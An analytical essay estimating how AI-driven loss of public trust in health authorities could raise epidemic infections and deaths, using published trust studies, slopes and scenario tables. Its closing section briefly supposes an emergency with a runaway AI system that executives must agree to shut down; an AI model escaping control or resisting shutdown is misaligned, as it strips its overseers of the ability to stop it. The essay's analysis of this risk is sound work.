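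In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. The AI image barely changed average demand for the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet's quality about 10 points lower, even when the photograph was real. If AI led another fifth of the public to suspect that a typical picture was AI-generated, and that suspicion caused the lower ratings, the average rating would fall by about 2 points.

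Falls in trust of 0, 2, 5 and 10 points therefore make a reasonable range. Zero fits the newspaper's follow-up survey of a different group in February 2026, which found no effect on trust. A 5-point fall would mean that the full effect of the quiz spread to health agencies and lasted. Only the American bridge experiment supports a fall of 10 points or more, and its participants were reacting to apparent news of a disaster.

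### Why the Lancet figures don't work in reverse

Bollyky and colleagues calculated that there would be 12.9% fewer infections if trust in the countries below Denmark rose to Denmark's level and trust in the top quarter of countries stayed the same. AI would presumably lower trust in Denmark too, so we can't conclude that a loss of trust would cause 12.9% more infections.

The size of the change also differs. If trust in government averages 50% across countries, with a standard deviation of 20 points, matching Denmark would raise trust by about 16 points on average, more than any AI experiment has lowered it. The average and standard deviation are assumptions, though roughly in line with international polls. The percentages aren't symmetrical either, because undoing a 12.9% cut takes a 14.8% increase.

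### A slope from the country comparison

The same study can supply a slope, meaning how fast infections rise as trust falls. Season, altitude, income, population density and earlier exposure to similar viruses account for 15.6% of the variation in infections, leaving 84.4%. Trust in government explains 7.4 of those 84.4 points. For a single factor, the correlation is the square root of the share explained:

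$$r = \sqrt{\frac{7.4}{84.4}} \approx 0.30$$

The same calculation for interpersonal trust, with 16.5 in place of 7.4, gives about 0.44. Both correlations are negative because more trust goes with fewer infections.

A correlation shows how closely two things move together but not how steeply one changes with the other. The steepness also depends on how widely each varies:

$$b = -r \times \frac{s_I}{s_T}$$

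Here $s_I$ and $s_T$ are the standard deviations of the logarithms of infections and trust. The assumed spread of trust makes $s_T$ about 0.4. Setting $s_I$ to 1 assumes that about two-thirds of countries have infection rates between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical rate. The slope is then −0.75, so a country with 1% less trust than another (49.5% instead of 50%) would have about 0.75% more infections.

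The Denmark calculation provides a check on the slope. If all countries counted equally and the logarithm of trust followed a bell curve, a slope of −0.75 would imply about 20% fewer infections, well above the published 12.9%. A slope of −0.45 reproduces the published figure, whose uncertainty interval corresponds to slopes from about −0.2 to −0.7. The mismatch at −0.75 may come from the assumed spreads, or from populous countries counting for more in the worldwide total. Since −0.45 relies on one fewer guess, it is the better central estimate, and −0.75 can serve as a high one.

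If trust falls from $T_0$ to $T_1$, infections are multiplied by $(T_1/T_0)^{b}$. With the central slope, $b = -0.45$, a fall in trust from 50% to 45% gives $0.9^{-0.45} \approx 1.049$, or 4.9% more infections.

| Fall in trust from 50% | More infections, central slope | More infections, high slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| 2 points | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 points | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 10 points | 10.6% | 18.2% |

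The study tested one factor at a time, so the slope for trust in government includes some of the effect of anything that accompanies that trust, such as low corruption. The figures in the table assume that the whole link is causal, which it probably isn't. They also assume a logarithmic scale, which makes a 2-point fall more harmful where trust is already low.

### A second route through movement and vaccination

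Comparisons within countries allow separate estimates of $c$ and $d$. In the May 2020 discussion paper by Bargain and Aminjonov, an increase of ten trusting people in every hundred was associated with 0.7 to 1.0 points fewer visits to shops and places of recreation, and with about 5% fewer deaths in Europe by mid-April. The version they published later that year roughly doubles both figures, to 1.9 to 2.0 points fewer visits and 10,000 fewer deaths (11%).

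The two versions imply nearly the same $d$, about 6% more deaths for each extra point of visits, but $c$ is 0.07 to 0.10 in the first and 0.19 to 0.20 in the second. Both cover the same regions and weeks, so the statistical method alone can change the answer by a factor of two. The value of $d$ is high because it comes from a month when deaths were growing exponentially and small differences compounded.

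*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 426 results on vaccination from 67 studies. The average correlation with vaccination, mostly measured as willingness to be vaccinated, was 0.10 for political trust and 0.18 for trust in public health authorities. If 70% of people are vaccinated, these correlations convert to 0.09 to 0.16 percentage points of vaccination per percentage point of trust.

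A simple calculation gives $d$. If 70% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine prevents 90% of deaths, deaths are 37% of what they would be without the vaccine. If 69% are vaccinated, the figure is 37.9%, which means 2.4% more deaths. This calculation ignores any protection that vaccinated people give others.

| Route | $c$ | $d$ | More deaths, 2-point fall | 5-point fall | 10-point fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
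| Movement, discussion paper | 0.07 to 0.10 | 6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Movement, published article | 0.19 to 0.20 | 6% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| Vaccination | 0.09 to 0.16 | 2.4% | 0.4% to 0.8% | 1.1% to 2.0% | 2.2% to 4.0% |

If trust does not fall, the estimated loss is again zero. The movement figures are calculated as if the regional measure, the share of people whose trust was above their country's average, were the share who trust the government.

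The values of $c$ are fairly close given how different the studies are. Monrovia fits too, since compliance there was about ten points higher among people with complete trust than among people with none, or 0.1 per point. A loss of ten points of trust seems to reduce compliance by one or two points. This is probably the most reliable number in the estimate, although most of the evidence for it is self-reported.

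The average combines results that vary by place and institution. In the pooled studies, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.34 in North America, 0.15 in Europe, and indistinguishable from zero elsewhere. None of the studies came from Africa, but *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* cites research in 18 African Union states, where more trust early in the pandemic went with more hand-washing and mask-wearing.

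Trust in the government predicted compliance better than trust in health authorities did (0.12 against 0.06), but trust in health authorities was the better predictor of vaccination (0.18 against 0.07). The compliance result conflicts with the twelve-country survey by Badman and colleagues, which linked mask-wearing and distancing to trust in health institutions. The pooled evidence is much larger, so cynicism about the government alone might weaken compliance with lockdown rules more than that survey suggests.

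### Low, middle and high results

The last choice is how much of the link between trust and infections to treat as causal. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* reviews 151 studies from 62 countries and, based on 63 of them, finds that a positive link between political trust and compliance is "not self-evident". In Dolan's analysis, the link between trust in government and infections disappeared once the model included interpersonal trust, corruption, inequality and income.

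On the other hand, the regional comparisons rule out differences between national governments as an explanation, and the effect is still of similar size. *A practical agenda* reports that four years into the pandemic, trust still best explained why outcomes differed between otherwise similar countries. Counting half of the link as causal is a judgement between these positions, not the result of a calculation.

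| Result | Fall in trust | Slope | Causal share | More infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0 points | −0.45 | Half | 0% |
| Middle | 2 points | −0.45 | Half | 0.9% |
| High | 10 points | −0.75 | All | 18% |

In an epidemic as deadly as COVID-19 up to September 2021, which killed about 11 million people by the estimates in the country comparison, the middle result would mean roughly 100,000 more deaths and the high one about 2 million. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The high result requires three unlikely things at once: an AI effect about as large as that of a fake disaster, a slope steeper than the published figures imply, and no confounding.

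### What moves the answer most

The next table starts from the middle result and changes one input at a time.

| Change | More infections |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% |
| AI doesn't lower trust | 0% |
| AI lowers trust by 10 points | 5.2% |
| None of the link is causal | 0% |
| All of the link is causal | 1.9% |
| Slope of −0.2 | 0.4% |
| Slope of −0.7 | 1.4% |
| Trust starts at 20% instead of 50% | 2.4% |
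| People regain half of the lost trust before the epidemic | 0.5% |

The estimate depends most on the size of the AI effect, which can reduce it to zero or multiply it by more than five. Nobody has measured that effect for a health agency over more than a few minutes. The causal share can also reduce the estimate to zero, but it can at most double it.

The drop could exceed ten points. In 2015 the share of people strongly agreeing that vaccines are safe ranged from 8% in Mongolia to 89% in Argentina, according to *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*. The later fall in the Philippines was about three-quarters as large as that range. An AI hoax that did as much damage as a real scandal would cause a drop far larger than any in the table.

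**Thresholds.** Using the slopes means assuming that small losses have small effects, which is wrong when an epidemic is close to dying out. Suppose each patient infects 0.95 others on average. One imported case then leads to an average of 20 cases in total before the chain ends. If slightly lower compliance raises the figure to 0.97, the total is 33, so a 2% rise in transmission causes 65% more cases. Above 1.0, the epidemic grows instead of ending.

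The Ebola epidemic in Congo may be near this point. Daily cases have been fairly steady since September, which suggests that each patient infects about one other person. Small changes in how many families report illness could therefore determine whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. By contrast, when a virus eventually infects nearly everyone, a small drop in compliance mostly changes when people catch it.

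Distrust can also turn into open resistance, which an estimate would miss if it assumed that response falls at a constant rate as trust falls. *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID-19 Vaccine* cites a history of smallpox outbreaks in which poor handling deepened distrust of the government, and the refusals and riots that followed made the outbreak worse.

If groups polarise, a 2-point average fall could mean that a fifth of the population lost 10 points and everyone else lost none. If that fifth started at 50%, the formula gives 1.0% more infections overall, almost the same as before. If they started at 20% and fell to 10%, it gives 3.4%. The effect could be larger still, because people who share a distrust often live near and infect one another. Cynicism spread by AI would then do more harm if it were concentrated among people who already doubt the authorities than if the same amount were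 spread evenly.

Polarisation can also reverse the sign of $c$. In the pooled studies, Americans who trusted President Trump more were less likely to comply or be vaccinated, so a fall in that trust might have raised compliance and vaccination. The effect of trust depends on what the trusted person recommends. *Who Do You Trust?* compares the movement of phone users in American counties before and after stay-at-home orders. Republican-leaning counties complied less than Democratic-leaning ones, but the gap shrank when Republican leaders gave the order. A divided country can therefore recover some compliance by choosing who delivers the message, at least where leaders of both parties agree.

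**Trust regained during the crisis.** *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021) found that Dutch people rallied around their institutions as cases rose in March 2020. Such a surge would cancel a loss of trust caused by AI only if it were larger among the people whose trust AI had reduced. If everyone's trust rises by 10 points at the start of an epidemic, people who had lost 2 points to AI are still 2 points below where they would have been.

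Fear is a better reason to expect little harm at first. In Italy in March 2020, even people who distrusted the government said they were following its advice, which puts $c$ close to zero in the first weeks. The loss would show up later, when fear fades and ordinary trust matters more.

How long the AI effect lasts matters as much. Vaccine confidence in the Philippines was recovering by 2020, two to three years after the dengue scandal. Other damage has lasted much longer. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld syphilis treatment from Black men to observe the disease. After the public learned of it, Black men living near Tuskegee sought formal medical care less often. A quiz about pictures is unlikely to have such a lasting effect, but a fabricated scandal like Tuskegee might if people kept believing it.

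### Why the result carries over poorly to an AI emergency

Both $c$ and $d$ come from epidemics, where an average is meaningful because millions of people each make a small decision. If compliance falls by one percentage point among ten million residents, 100,000 people behave differently. But if five executives have to agree to shut down a dangerous system, a slightly lower average willingness matters only if one of them refuses, which may prevent the shutdown.

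No one has measured how much less likely a security team is to act on a warning when it trusts the sender less, and there has been no emergency with a runaway AI system from which to estimate $d$. A bank run involves enough people for averages to make sense, but it has a threshold, so a slope estimated from calm weeks would be of little use for predicting what happens when a run starts.

The estimate also assumes that trust falls slowly before the crisis, for reasons unrelated to its cause. In an AI emergency, the crisis itself could discredit the company that built the system and the officials who allowed it within hours, just as they were asking people to believe them. The dengue vaccine scandal in the Philippines, where the government had given out the product, is probably closer to that situation than any experiment on AI-generated pictures.
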